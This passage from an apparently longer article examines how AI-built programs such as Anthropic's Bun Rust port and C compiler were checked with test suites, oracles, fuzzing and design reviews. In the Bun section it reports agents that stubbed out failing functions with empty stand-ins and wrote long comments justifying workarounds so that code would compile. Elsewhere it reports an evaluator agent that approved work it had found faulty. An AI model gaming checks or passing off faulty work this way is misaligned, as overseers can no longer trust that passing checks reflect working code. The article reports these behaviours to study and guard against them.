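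Having fewer slow, complicated tests also helps. With 20 end-to-end tests at the same error rate, only about 10% of runs would raise a false alarm. The shop could keep those 20 for its most important paths and use fakes to test most failures at the boundaries. A fake provider can be set to lose its reply in every run, so a failure in that test is much more likely to come from the shop's code than from the network.

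## Large AI-built programs held to a system-wide test suite

Some AI-built programs are too large for anyone to read in full, so their developers have relied mainly on whole-system tests to check them. Several well-documented examples come from Anthropic, whose own engineers wrote the accounts.

### Porting half a million lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript programs, installs the packages they need and runs their tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must manage the release of memory themselves. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that this led to repeated mistakes in Bun, such as using memory after releasing it. The Rust compiler rejects many of these mistakes, so he had agents translate the whole program into Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable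 5 model for much of the port.

The old program had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Up to 64 agents worked on it at once:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how Zig patterns should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial and then the rest. One agent wrote the code, two looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.
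3. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. Agents got the program to start, then got its commands working, and then fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both versions. On Debian Linux, 60,624 tests made 1,386,826 checks. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in the two days after the first run on the test servers. Sumner reports that no test was skipped or deleted.

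The compiler also checked part of the structure. The Zig version was a single unit, so any part could depend on any other. Sumner wanted about 100 crates (Rust's packages), which can't have circular dependencies, so agents had to move code until none remained. This gives the same protection as OpenAI's import rules, but it is built into the language.

The reviewing agents caught faults that the compiler accepted. In one, Bun passed a block of memory to a library that finishes closing a connection later, but Rust would have released the block immediately. The library would then have used the released memory and released it a second time. The reviewer received only the diff and instructions to assume that the code was wrong. It could probably find this fault because the library's behaviour is public, so a model can learn it in training. Training would not help with a private rule like the shop's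 retry rule.

### What the supervising engineer did

Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he usually had the workflow's instructions changed instead of fixing the code by hand. Early on, for example, agents ran Git commands that interfered with one another's work, so he banned those commands.

A more worrying problem arose when Sumner asked for all the crates to compile. Agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Empty functions compile, so the compiler could not catch the stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

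Before merging the port, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried a number of commands himself, and read a lot of the Rust code beside the Zig original. This review was only partial, since nobody could have read the million added lines closely in 11 days. Sumner also knew the program unusually well and had ported code between languages before, so a less experienced supervisor might not get the same result.

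The work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Neither figure includes the years of work that went into the test suite.

### Nineteen regressions that the tests missed

The port had introduced 19 known regressions by the time of Sumner's account, all since fixed. He describes four of them:

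| What differed in the Rust version | What went wrong | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary step sat inside a check that Rust removes from release builds. | Live updating of web pages broke. | In release builds of some React projects |
| A conversion rejected an odd number of bytes, where the Zig version ignored the last one. | Bun crashed. | When reading certain malformed text |
| A temporary value of 64 replaced a block size of 2,048. | Bun crashed. | In projects with very many file names |
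| Bun processed colour codes after inserting package names instead of before. | A stray "r" appeared after the names. | On one interactive update screen |

The third is a whole-system flaw. According to a comment beside the temporary value, a later phase would supply the right one, but none did. The temporary value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the lower limit. These projects then ran into an old counting error that the agents had copied from the Zig version, where the limit had been too high for anyone to reach in practice.

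A program can also fail a test because it has improved. One test required Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The new parser used less memory for each level and could read the file, so the test failed. In such cases, someone has to decide whether to change the program or the test.

After the merge, the team began fuzzing Bun's parsers around the clock, which means running them on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if any make them fail. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes. Some of those faults may be older than the port, but the test suite had still missed them.

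Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June 2026, and Sumner says "barely anyone noticed". The developer Simon Willison (2026) independently confirmed in July that Claude Code contained Bun 1.4.0, which was not yet in a stable release. Such wide use is good evidence that the Rust version has no common, obvious faults. But Claude Code is one program and uses only some of Bun's features.

### A C compiler with GCC as its reference

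A compiler turns source code into instructions that a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote one for C from scratch in early 2026. They worked for two weeks, in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000. The compiler, about 100,000 lines of code, could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

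These agents had less supervision than Sumner's. Each chose its own next task, claimed it by creating a text file, and merged its work with the others'. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, put most of his effort into the agents' environment, including the tests, because he reasoned that flawed tests would lead the agents to solve the wrong problem.

The test suites made it easy to divide the work because each agent could take a different failing test. Building the Linux kernel was harder because it was one huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, a long-established open-source compiler, as an oracle:

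1. Compile a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the kernel works, look elsewhere for the fault.
3. If it doesn't, give some of the remaining files back to GCC and try again.

If each attempt halves the number of suspect files, about ten attempts are enough to find one bad file among 1,000. Different agents could also work on different sets of files and so find different faults.

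This search works best when a single file causes the failure. Carlini also had to find pairs of files that failed together but worked separately. Random selection is a poor way to find these because, if the new compiler handles a random tenth of the files, it gets both files of a particular pair in only about one attempt in 100. Carlini therefore also used delta debugging, which systematically narrows down a failing combination.

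### What continuous integration could not fix

Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini responded by setting up continuous integration, which automatically tests each submitted change, and enforced the results more strictly.

The agents' own quick tests could easily miss this kind of damage. To save time, each agent could run a random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests, and different agents got different samples. If a change breaks just one test, an agent running a 10% sample has a 10% chance of catching it. If all 16 agents test the same version, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. With 1% samples, that chance is about 15%.

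Carlini gives no failure rates from before and after he added continuous integration. He says he tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, and that new features and fixes "frequently broke existing functionality". Continuous integration can block such changes, but the agent still has to find changes that work.

Some of those limitations were serious. Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start on x86 processors. The new compiler's version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so the compiler used GCC for that step. The new compiler's own assembler and linker, which do the last stages of building a program, were still faulty, and the compiler couldn't build every project.

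### What outsiders found in the compiler

Anthropic published the compiler's source code, so other people could examine it. John Regehr (2026) leads a research group that developed Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs to test compilers. An early test by someone else had found that the new compiler silently gave wrong results for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

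Regehr ran YARPGen repeatedly and had OpenAI's Codex fix each fault it exposed. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 more programs from each tool revealed no wrong results. If the programs are independent, the error rate is below about 1.5 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the kinds of program these tools generate.

The 11 faults were basic. Most involved confusing signed numbers with unsigned ones, which can't be negative, or mixing up number sizes. For example, negating 8 as an unsigned 32-bit number should give 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat the result as −8. Regehr says nobody would find faults like these in a serious compiler. The compiler had passed 99% of most test suites and built Linux despite having such faults.

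In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) reviewed the code itself. He has spent much of his career on compilers, including Clang, one of GCC's main rivals. He found a coherent textbook design, but several choices seemed aimed at passing tests rather than handling C in general. He doubted that the compiler would work well beyond its test suite.

Regehr's results partly support that doubt, since the compiler failed on unfamiliar programs. He had thought the design might be too specialised to repair, but 11 fixes were enough for the programs he tested. He did not try to judge the quality of the code or of Codex's fixes, so his tests don't settle Lattner's concern about the design.

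*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) tested existing and AI-generated versions of ten utility programs with random input (fuzzing), and found 19 distinct failures in the existing versions and five in the AI-generated ones. Only crashes and hangs counted as failures, so a program that quickly printed a wrong answer would have passed.

### Agents that test a web application in a browser

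Anthropic has also had agents build new web applications over several hours. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) summarises an early version of this work. Agents had marked features as complete after running unit tests or sending requests from the command line, so Anthropic gave them a way to check features in a real browser.

Anthropic later described a system with three agents. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the application, and an evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would. At first, the generator and evaluator agreed on testable criteria before each stage. One stage of building a program for making video games had 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

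Claude Opus 4.5 built this program twice, once with a single agent and once with all three. The single agent's version looked reasonable at first, but the characters in a game did not respond to the controls. The connection between the characters' definitions and the code that ran the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where. The three-agent version cost more than 20 times as much and produced a playable game, though a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

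This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the browser tests, because the second version also had a planner, which expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features. The faults the evaluator reported are better evidence. In a music program built with Opus 4.6, the evaluator found that users could not move clips along the timeline, and later that the record button switched on and off without recording any sound. The program took about four hours to build and cost $124.

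Early versions of the evaluator found real faults but approved the work anyway. The engineer read its logs for judgments they disagreed with and revised its instructions over several rounds. Even then, it missed faults in less accessible features. The evaluator became less useful once Opus 4.6 could handle more of the work unaided, though it still helped with the hardest parts.

### Where the oracles came from

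The main difference between these projects is how much they could borrow:

| Project | What decided if the program was right | Where that came from |
|---|---|---|
| Bun | The test suite, the Zig version and the Rust compiler | Earlier work on Bun and on Rust |
| C compiler | Test suites, GCC and existing programs such as Linux | Decades of other people's work |
| Web applications | The specification and agreed criteria | Agents, working from a one-sentence request |

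Lattner argues that even the compiler's design came partly from earlier work, because the model had learned from the code of GCC and LLVM, another major compiler project. Abenhaïm notes that, unlike Bun, his own change had no oracles.

An inherited test suite also goes out of date as the original program changes. Willison (2026) quotes Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, as saying that in a little over three weeks, curl had gained more than 200 bug fixes that none of several Rust rewrites had. A rewrite could pass every test that existed when it began and still lack all of these fixes.

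Most new products have much less existing material to test against. An evaluator that tests against a planner's interpretation of a request could approve card refunds even if the shop's owner wanted store credit.

Once a program exists, though, its current version can serve as an oracle for changes that aren't supposed to alter its behavior. Moving the shop's refunds onto the queue was meant to make the page respond faster without changing how much customers received. A test could run the versions from before and after Change 3, press the refund button once in each, and withhold every reply from the provider. The old version would send 40 pounds and show an error, while the new one would send 160 pounds.

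### Speed, structure and later changes

A test suite checks performance only if somebody writes performance tests. Bun's suite includes tests for memory leaks, and Sumner ran separate speed comparisons in which the Rust version was 2% to 5% faster. The C compiler passed its tests, but the programs it produced ran slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off.

The compiler's agents often duplicated features the program already had, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates and another to criticise the design. He considers the resulting code reasonable but nowhere near expert quality. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in "unsafe" blocks, where the Rust compiler can't guarantee that memory is used correctly. Sumner accepted this to stay close to the original design and plans to reduce the amount.

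Maintainability becomes clear only when people try to change the program. The evidence from the C compiler is mixed. Opus 4.6 kept breaking existing features, which may partly reflect the limits of an older model, but Codex fixed 11 faults with little guidance. Sumner says the Rust version of Bun feels familiar to his team because it closely follows the Zig version, but that would not help a newcomer who didn't know the Zig code. He was also writing less than two months after the merge, which is too soon to rule out structural erosion.

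## Periodic review of the whole design

Structural erosion, the gradual worsening of a program's internal structure, rarely makes a test fail, so somebody has to look for it deliberately. A design review is time set aside to examine the structure of the whole system. In *Architecture Reviews*, Booch (2010) gives three reasons to hold one: to gain confidence in a design, to reason about alternatives, and to deal with "architectural rot".

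It is easy to confuse a design review with code review or with a specification audit of the kind Abenhaïm ran:

| | Code review | Specification audit | Design review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people examine | One change | The code and the specification | The structure of the whole system |
| What they judge it by | The task | Whether the two agree | The intended design, and situations the system has to cope with |
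| When | Before accepting each change | Usually when a feature is finished | On a schedule or at a milestone |
| A question about refunds | Does this diff move refunds onto the queue? | Does the code pay refunds the way the specification says? | What does the queue repeat, and what happens if those tasks run twice? |

An audit misses a flaw that is in both the specification and the code. For example, the shop's specification might describe the retries and the refunds but never limit each refund to one payment. Harrison and Avgeriou (2012), in *Pattern-Based Architecture Reviews*, point out that qualities such as reliability and performance belong to the whole system, so the architecture strongly influences them. The shop can therefore be unreliable even though none of its files is unreliable by itself.

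### Recovering the structure and comparing it with the plan

Reviewers first need to know what the system is for. In its guidance, NASA's software architecture review board asks each project for a written problem statement that includes the stakeholders' success criteria. The statement for the shop's refunds could be as short as "Customers get their money back within a week, and never more than they paid."

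The reviewers then work out how the program is really built. A tool can read the import statements and map which packages use which, but the map will be incomplete. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a benchmark in which ten such tools found, on average, 77% of the dependencies in the test code. Imports also show little about connections that form while the program runs. For example, the code that queues a refund and the code that later pays it might share only the name of the task. Reviewers therefore also list the queues, databases, timers and outside services, and what uses each of them. An agent can draft this list, and some participants in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion already use AI tools to reconstruct the architecture of old systems. Somebody should still check a few entries against the code.

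A reflexion model systematically compares the recovered structure with the intended one. The reviewers draw the parts they think the system has, with arrows for the dependencies they expect, and assign each source file to a part. A program then sorts the dependencies into those expected and present, those present but unexpected, and those expected but missing. An unexpected dependency from the shop's marketing code to the payment provider would be worth investigating, since either the code or the drawing could be wrong.

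Few teams seem to review their whole design regularly. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites a survey of 395 developers, which found that architecture documentation was mostly incomplete, informal and outdated, and that developers seldom checked whether the code conformed to it.

### Running scenarios through the design

A program can match its drawing perfectly and still be a bad design, so reviewers also imagine particular events and trace what the system would do. The best-known procedure for this is the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its main steps are:

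1. The project's leaders explain the business goals, and the architect explains the design and its main approaches, such as using a background queue.
2. The group turns broad goals, such as "reliable", into concrete scenarios and ranks each by its importance and by how hard it will be to achieve.
3. The reviewers trace the top scenarios through the design and ask which decisions determine the outcome.
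4. A wider group of users, operators and developers suggests more scenarios and votes on them, and the reviewers trace the most popular.
5. The reviewers report the risks they found, grouped by common cause.

A usable scenario names an event, the conditions in which it happens and a measurable response. A scenario for refunds might read, "The provider pays a 40-pound refund during normal trading, but its reply never arrives. The customer receives 40 pounds in total, and staff can see the refund's status within an hour."

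Tracing this scenario leads to the retry rule. In ATAM, a decision is a sensitivity point if some quality depends heavily on it, and a tradeoff point if several qualities do. The number of retries is a tradeoff point because more retries let more photograph jobs succeed but also increase the maximum the shop can lose on one refund. Giving each refund its own key removes the conflict.

The scenario also suggests a question about everything else on the queue. Suppose that by the time of the review it runs four kinds of task:

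| Queued task | What happens if it runs twice | Safe to repeat? |
|---|---|---|
| Resize a photograph | The shop gets the same small photograph again. | Yes |
| Email a receipt | The customer gets two emails. | Mostly |
| Subtract a sold item from the stock count | The count drops by two. | No |
| Pay a refund | The provider pays the customer twice. | No |

Making the list takes a few minutes and reveals a second flaw, in the stock count, that nobody was looking for. Reviewers can check any shared component the same way, by listing everything that uses it and asking whether each one meets the component's conditions.

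### Making sure that somebody repairs the faults

Each risk needs an owner, a date, and a way to tell that the repair worked. For the refund, the check could be the end-to-end test with lost replies. Many reviews probably fail at this follow-up. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected architecture violations four months later. Architects often changed the architecture model instead of the code, which is right if the model was out of date but is also the easiest way to make a violation disappear.

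Research has a similar imbalance. Ahmad, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Degradation*, reviewed 284 studies and concluded that the field is mature at detecting degradation but much less developed at repairing it. They counted 395 proposed approaches to repair, but these are scattered and poorly connected to detection methods.

### What AT&T's reviews saved

Most of the evidence that design reviews are worthwhile comes from large companies in the 1990s, and the most detailed figures are from AT&T. In *Architecture reviews*, Maranzano, Rozsypal and colleagues (2005) describe a practice they had developed over the previous decade to find problems before they became expensive to fix and to give senior managers timely information. Maranzano had represented AT&T Bell Laboratories in two SEI workshops in 1995 and 1996. Abowd, Bass and colleagues (1997) published the figures from these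 workshops in *Recommended Best Industrial Practice for Software Architecture Evaluation*.

AT&T had held about 300 full reviews, all on projects of at least 700 staff days. A review took 70 staff days on average, and over eight years project managers reported that reviews had reduced project costs by an average of 10%. At those averages, a review would save as much staff time as it took on a project of 700 staff days, and ten times as much on a project of 7,000.

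The 10% saving is the weakest part of this calculation because it is only what the managers perceived, and none of them could see what the same project would have cost without a review. A manager who has just spent 70 staff days on a review also has some reason to believe it was worthwhile. If the true saving were 5%, the break-even point would be 1,400 staff days. The cost of a review is also an estimate from project managers, but people can usually judge how long they spent in meetings more accurately than what would have gone wrong.

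Other workshop participants had less data. Several consultants said that repeat customers provided over 80% of their business, so the customers at least thought the reviews were worth paying for. Participants also told stories about particular projects. An early review of an electronic funds transfer system found that it could move 50 billion dollars a night, only half of what was needed. Another team, which had no review, expected to rewrite a customer accounting system in two years. Seven years later it had rebuilt the system three times and still missed its performance goals. People choose such stories because they are striking, so the stories show what reviews can find but not how often they find it.

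A smaller review may be a better guide for a small team. It had taken the SEI's evaluators 14 days to examine ten programs of 5,000 to 100,000 lines with an earlier scenario-based method.

None of this fully applies to a program that agents are already writing. The SEI recommends holding a review early, while decisions are still easy to change, but a periodic review mostly finds faults in code that has already been written. Agents may have made such faults easier to repair. Nobody seems to have measured how much periodic design reviews save in AI-written software.

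Two of the workshops' findings probably do apply. When a team describes its system to prepare for a review, the developers often discover that they have been making different assumptions about its parts. That seems at least as likely when agents wrote most of the parts. Abowd and colleagues also recommend using reviewers from outside the project. *Software Architecture Review* (2009), a survey of practice, found that respondents rarely did this and mostly relied on informal judgment based on experience.

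### How erosion builds up when agents extend their own code

The clearest evidence that AI-written programs need periodic design review comes from *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 36 programming problems split into 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of each problem, an agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, a fresh session with no memory of the earlier work receives the code from the previous checkpoint and a new specification. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal structure and work with it at later checkpoints.

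In one problem, an agent has to build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. If the agent writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version, it has to rework that logic twice.

The researchers ran 15 models and measured two kinds of decline. The first is their version of structural erosion, which is narrower than the usual meaning. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, roughly one more than the number of places where a function branches, and gives each function a mass:

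**mass = complexity × √(lines of code)**

**erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions**

Suppose a program has two functions that each have 25 lines and a complexity of 5, and a third that has 100 lines and a complexity of 15. The small functions each have a mass of 5 × √25 = 25, and the large one has a mass of 15 × √100 = 150. Erosion is 150 ÷ 200, or 75%. If a developer split the large function into three, each with a complexity of 6 or less, erosion would fall to zero. The split might improve the design, or the three pieces together might be as hard to follow as the original function.

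The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some increase is natural as a program grows, but it can also be needless. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Seven command-line options each had their own nearly identical pair of branches, and the agent never moved the repeated logic into a shared function.

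The agents were also often wrong. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is strict because tests from earlier checkpoints still count, so one early mistake can make all the later checkpoints fail. Counting only the tests for new features, it passed 28.1% of checkpoints.

Newer models did not always write tidier code. Average erosion fell across four OpenAI models, from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but it rose from 0.70 to 0.76 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

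### The comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub, sampling up to 30 commits from each:

| | Agents | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The first two rows show a large difference, and it holds for hobby projects as well as famous ones. The last row is less reliable because a step for an agent is a whole new set of features, while a step for a GitHub project is the gap between two sampled commits, which could be almost any amount of work. The agents were also building small programs quickly from nothing, without anyone reading the code, while most of the GitHub projects had presumably had some review and cleanup. The table therefore compares unsupervised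 agents with maintained projects, and doesn't show how agents would do under a maintainer or how people would do alone and in a hurry.

Some of the recent GitHub code must be AI-written too. Among 321 projects with enough commits both before and after January 2024, 59% were more eroded afterwards, but the typical change was small (0.014).

### Guidance that helps at the start

The researchers also gave three models extra instructions. An "anti-slop" prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and a "plan-first" prompt required a written plan before any code.

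| Model | Erosion: plain, anti-slop, plan-first | Checkpoints with every test passed: plain, anti-slop, plan-first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64, 0.42, 0.55 | 11.2%, 11.2%, 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51, 0.28, 0.39 | 10.7%, 9.2%, 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49, 0.21, 0.29 | 14.8%, 9.2%, 8.2% |

Both prompts made the code cleaner at first, but its quality then declined at about the same rate as without them. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish with the anti-slop prompt. The paper gives the largest reduction in starting erosion as a third in one place and 62.3% in another.

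With the guidance, cost per checkpoint rose by 12.1% on average, and fewer checkpoints passed every test. For GPT-5.5, the number that passed fell from 29 of 196 (14.8%) to 18 (9.2%). That is a difference of only 11 checkpoints, so a few early mistakes that carried forward could explain much of it.

Code that starts out better but declines at the same rate still becomes just as eroded, only later. If a prompt lowers initial erosion by 22 percentage points, and erosion then rises by the agents' average of 2.6 points per checkpoint, after about eight more checkpoints the program is as eroded as it would have been at the start without the prompt. Good advice in a context file therefore doesn't replace restructuring the code from time to time, although the benchmark didn't test whether restructuring would work.

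### Why architectural smells didn't increase

Evidence from real projects is less alarming. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam followed 74 established Java projects from six months before they adopted coding agents to six months after. They compared each project's change over that period with the change in 77 similar projects that showed no sign of agents when the researchers chose them. This comparison removes the effects of constant differences between the groups and of any trend that affects both equally.

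Adopting agents increased the amount of code by 12.8% (p = 0.003) but changed the number of architectural smells by only 1.1% (p = 0.82). The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7% because the programs grew, so the drop is not evidence that agents improve architecture.

"No change" is a little too strong, because the 95% confidence interval for the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%. Dependencies on less stable packages rose by 5.8%, but the rise was no longer significant after correcting for testing four kinds of smell. The analysis tool also failed on some projects, especially the largest.

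These results and the benchmark's can both be right because SlopCodeBench measures the code inside functions, while the smells concern how classes and packages depend on one another. A 240-line main function, for example, doesn't create a circular chain of dependencies. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complex code within modules while respecting the boundaries between them, though they haven't tested this. They cite a consistent finding from He and colleagues, who studied 806 projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor and found that complexity rose by 41% and the amount of code by 28.6%.

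The Java projects also differed from the benchmark. They had an established structure for agents to imitate and people who could reject a bad change, and agents wrote only some of the new code. In the benchmark, the agent could imitate only its own earlier code. Six months may also be too short for smells to appear, since a circular chain can take several changes to form. Larsen and Moghaddam see no reason to tighten architectural safeguards in the short term, but they recommend counting smells directly and checking again after a year or more. They also expect that new projects, where agents shape the architecture from the start, could turn out differently.

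Neither measure would have detected the refund flaw, because Change 3 didn't need to create a complex function or a circular dependency. Such measures can help reviewers decide where to look, but reviewers need to work through a scenario to find a flaw like this.

### AI reviewers of structure

An agent could carry out much of a design review. It doesn't tire of listing every task on a queue, and a fresh session has no attachment to the design. Its usefulness depends on whether it notices structural problems and whether acting on its advice improves the code. On the first question, the small models that Su and colleagues tested recognised most violations of recorded decisions when given the relevant code. There is much less evidence on the second.

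In *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, Sagenschneider (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 make the same 60 changes, one after another, to two versions of a small web application for a veterinary clinic. Each change added or revised a business rule. In the first version, built with the Spring framework, a new rule was usually another statement in an existing function. In the second, built with OfficeFloor, where Sagenschneider works, a new rule was a new function connected to a pipeline.

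The agent worked under five conditions, with ten runs of each:

- It received only the change request.
- The prompt also asked for well-structured code.
- An automatic check sent badly structured changes back once for improvement.
- The prompt included the formula that the check used.
- A second agent reviewed each change for structure, and the first agent then acted on the review.

The condition barely affected the total complexity of the finished programs, but it did affect how that complexity was arranged. Across the first four conditions, 11 measures of arrangement varied 2.7 to 10 times as much in the Spring version as in the OfficeFloor version. Only the AI reviewer condition noticeably changed the arrangement of the OfficeFloor version. The reviewer led the agent to gather the code into fewer, larger concentrations, without changing how strongly the parts depended on one another.

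It is hard to say whether that was an improvement. Orlanski and colleagues treat it as decline when complexity collects in a few functions, yet in Sagenschneider's experiment the codebase with more concentrated complexity did better on comprehension, cost and time. An AI reviewer can change a program's structure, but people don't agree on which structure to aim for, so a team should specify the structure it wants before asking for a review.

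The changes also affected correctness. The agent implemented each rule correctly at over 99% of checkpoints, but fewer checkpoints passed every test in most comparisons with the plain request. Small error rates can cause this. If each of 60 rules is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 60 are right only 55% of the time. Tests should therefore run again after any restructuring that a reviewer prompts.

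Most importantly for whole-system flaws, the reviewing agent saw only the request and the diff for each change. It reviewed the code's structure, but with the same narrow view as a human code reviewer. OpenAI's recurring clean-up by agents comes closer to a periodic review of the whole program, but nobody has published a comparison of results with and without it.

For now, an AI design reviewer is most useful for work that people can check. A prompt like "List every task on the queue, with the line that adds it, and describe what happens if it runs twice" is better than "Is this architecture good?" because a developer can verify the answer in minutes. Using a different model from the one that wrote the code may also help. One participant in van Heesch and colleagues' discussion passes requirements between models to have them criticize each other's output.

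### How often to hold a review

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. The team reviews the design every *T* weeks, and each review takes 16 hours. New flaws arise at a rate of 0.5 a week, and each flaw causes 2 hours of extra work for every week it stays in the program.

The reviews cost 16/*T* hours a week. Flaws arise at any point between two reviews, so on average each stays for *T*/2 weeks and causes 2 × *T*/2 = *T* hours of extra work. With 0.5 new flaws a week, that comes to *T*/2 hours a week:

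**weekly cost = 16/*T* + *T*/2**

The first term falls and the second rises as reviews become less frequent. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at *T* = √32, or about 5.7 weeks.

| Weeks between reviews | Reviewing (hours a week) | Extra work (hours a week) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 13 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 7.7 |
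| 26 | 0.6 | 13.0 | 13.6 |

Any review interval from four to eight weeks costs at most about 6% more than the best one, so the exact choice within that range matters little. Weekly or half-yearly reviews cost more than twice as much as reviews at the best interval.

Now suppose that agents help the team make four times as many changes, and flaws arise four times as fast. The extra work becomes 2*T* hours a week, and the best interval halves to about 2.8 weeks, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the rate at which flaws arise. If the team used to make 20 changes a week and now makes 80, the number of changes between reviews doubles from about 113 to about 226, even if the team reviews at the best interval. Each review may therefore take longer.

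The more staff time a review takes, the longer the best interval between reviews. At AT&T's 70 staff days, or about 560 hours, the best interval with the original flaw rate would be about 33 weeks. If agents did most of the listing and comparing and cut the time from 16 hours to 4, the best interval would be about 2.8 weeks.

The model assumes that flaws arise at a steady rate, that each one causes the same amount of extra work every week, that the team repairs flaws as soon as a review finds them, and that a repair takes the same amount of work whenever it happens. Its least realistic assumption is that every review finds every flaw. If each review has only a 50% chance of finding a given flaw, the average flaw stays for 1.5*T* weeks instead of *T*/2, and the best interval drops to about 3.3 weeks. Even that is optimistic, because it treats each review as an independent chance to find the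 flaw. If no reviewer asks what happens when a task runs twice, more frequent reviews will keep missing the refund flaw.

The assumption of steady extra work fits tangled code, which slows down every change a little, but it doesn't fit the refund flaw. That flaw does no harm until the provider's reply goes missing, and then the shop loses money within minutes. For parts of a system like this, a team can also hold a short review whenever a certain kind of change comes up. At the shop, a rule to review the queue before adding a new kind of task to it would have applied to Change 3 on the day that change was written.

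## What the practices cost and how far they overlap

Looking over the shop's queue before adding a new kind of task takes a few minutes. Applying all five practices to every change would take far longer, and much of that work would fall on people who already struggle to read everything agents write.

### Tokens and time

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, the team that couldn't prove specifications improved its code reported on Reddit that working from a specification typically used two to three times as many tokens (the small units of text by which AI companies charge) as direct prompting and took about twice as long. This estimate is unverified but plausible, since the two-agent method in SpecFirst also cost up to 130% more.

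If a feature takes 1 million tokens with direct prompting and 2.5 million with a specification, the specification must prevent more than 1.5 million tokens of rework to save tokens overall. Interviewees who mentioned savings meant avoided rework rather than a smaller bill, and one complained that planning used 80% of the tokens.

How much this matters depends on who pays. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers at one software company each used an average of $856 worth of Claude Code in April 2026, up from $42 the previous July. A workflow that doubled April's use would add $856 a month per developer, which is small compared with a developer's salary but a lot for somebody working alone. Abenhaïm's single change cost $2,430, nearly three times the April average. In Agarwal and colleagues' interviews, the people who paid for their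 own tokens were the most worried about the cost.

Interviewees also said that they now spent less time writing code and more time planning it. They credited faster delivery to AI in general rather than to specifications. Some doubted that delivery was faster, because checking the code took as long as before.

However, people are poor judges of how long AI-assisted work takes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in their own projects. AI tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer apply, but people have probably not become much better at estimating time. Any practitioner's figure for time lost or saved is therefore rough unless someone timed the work.

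### Who reads the specification

A specification can expose a misunderstanding only if a person reads it. Most of the tool users in Agarwal and colleagues' study read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Several found long, agent-written specifications tiring to read. Some tool makers reported the opposite, because reading a concise specification had replaced reading code. People who read specifications in full typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed them together.

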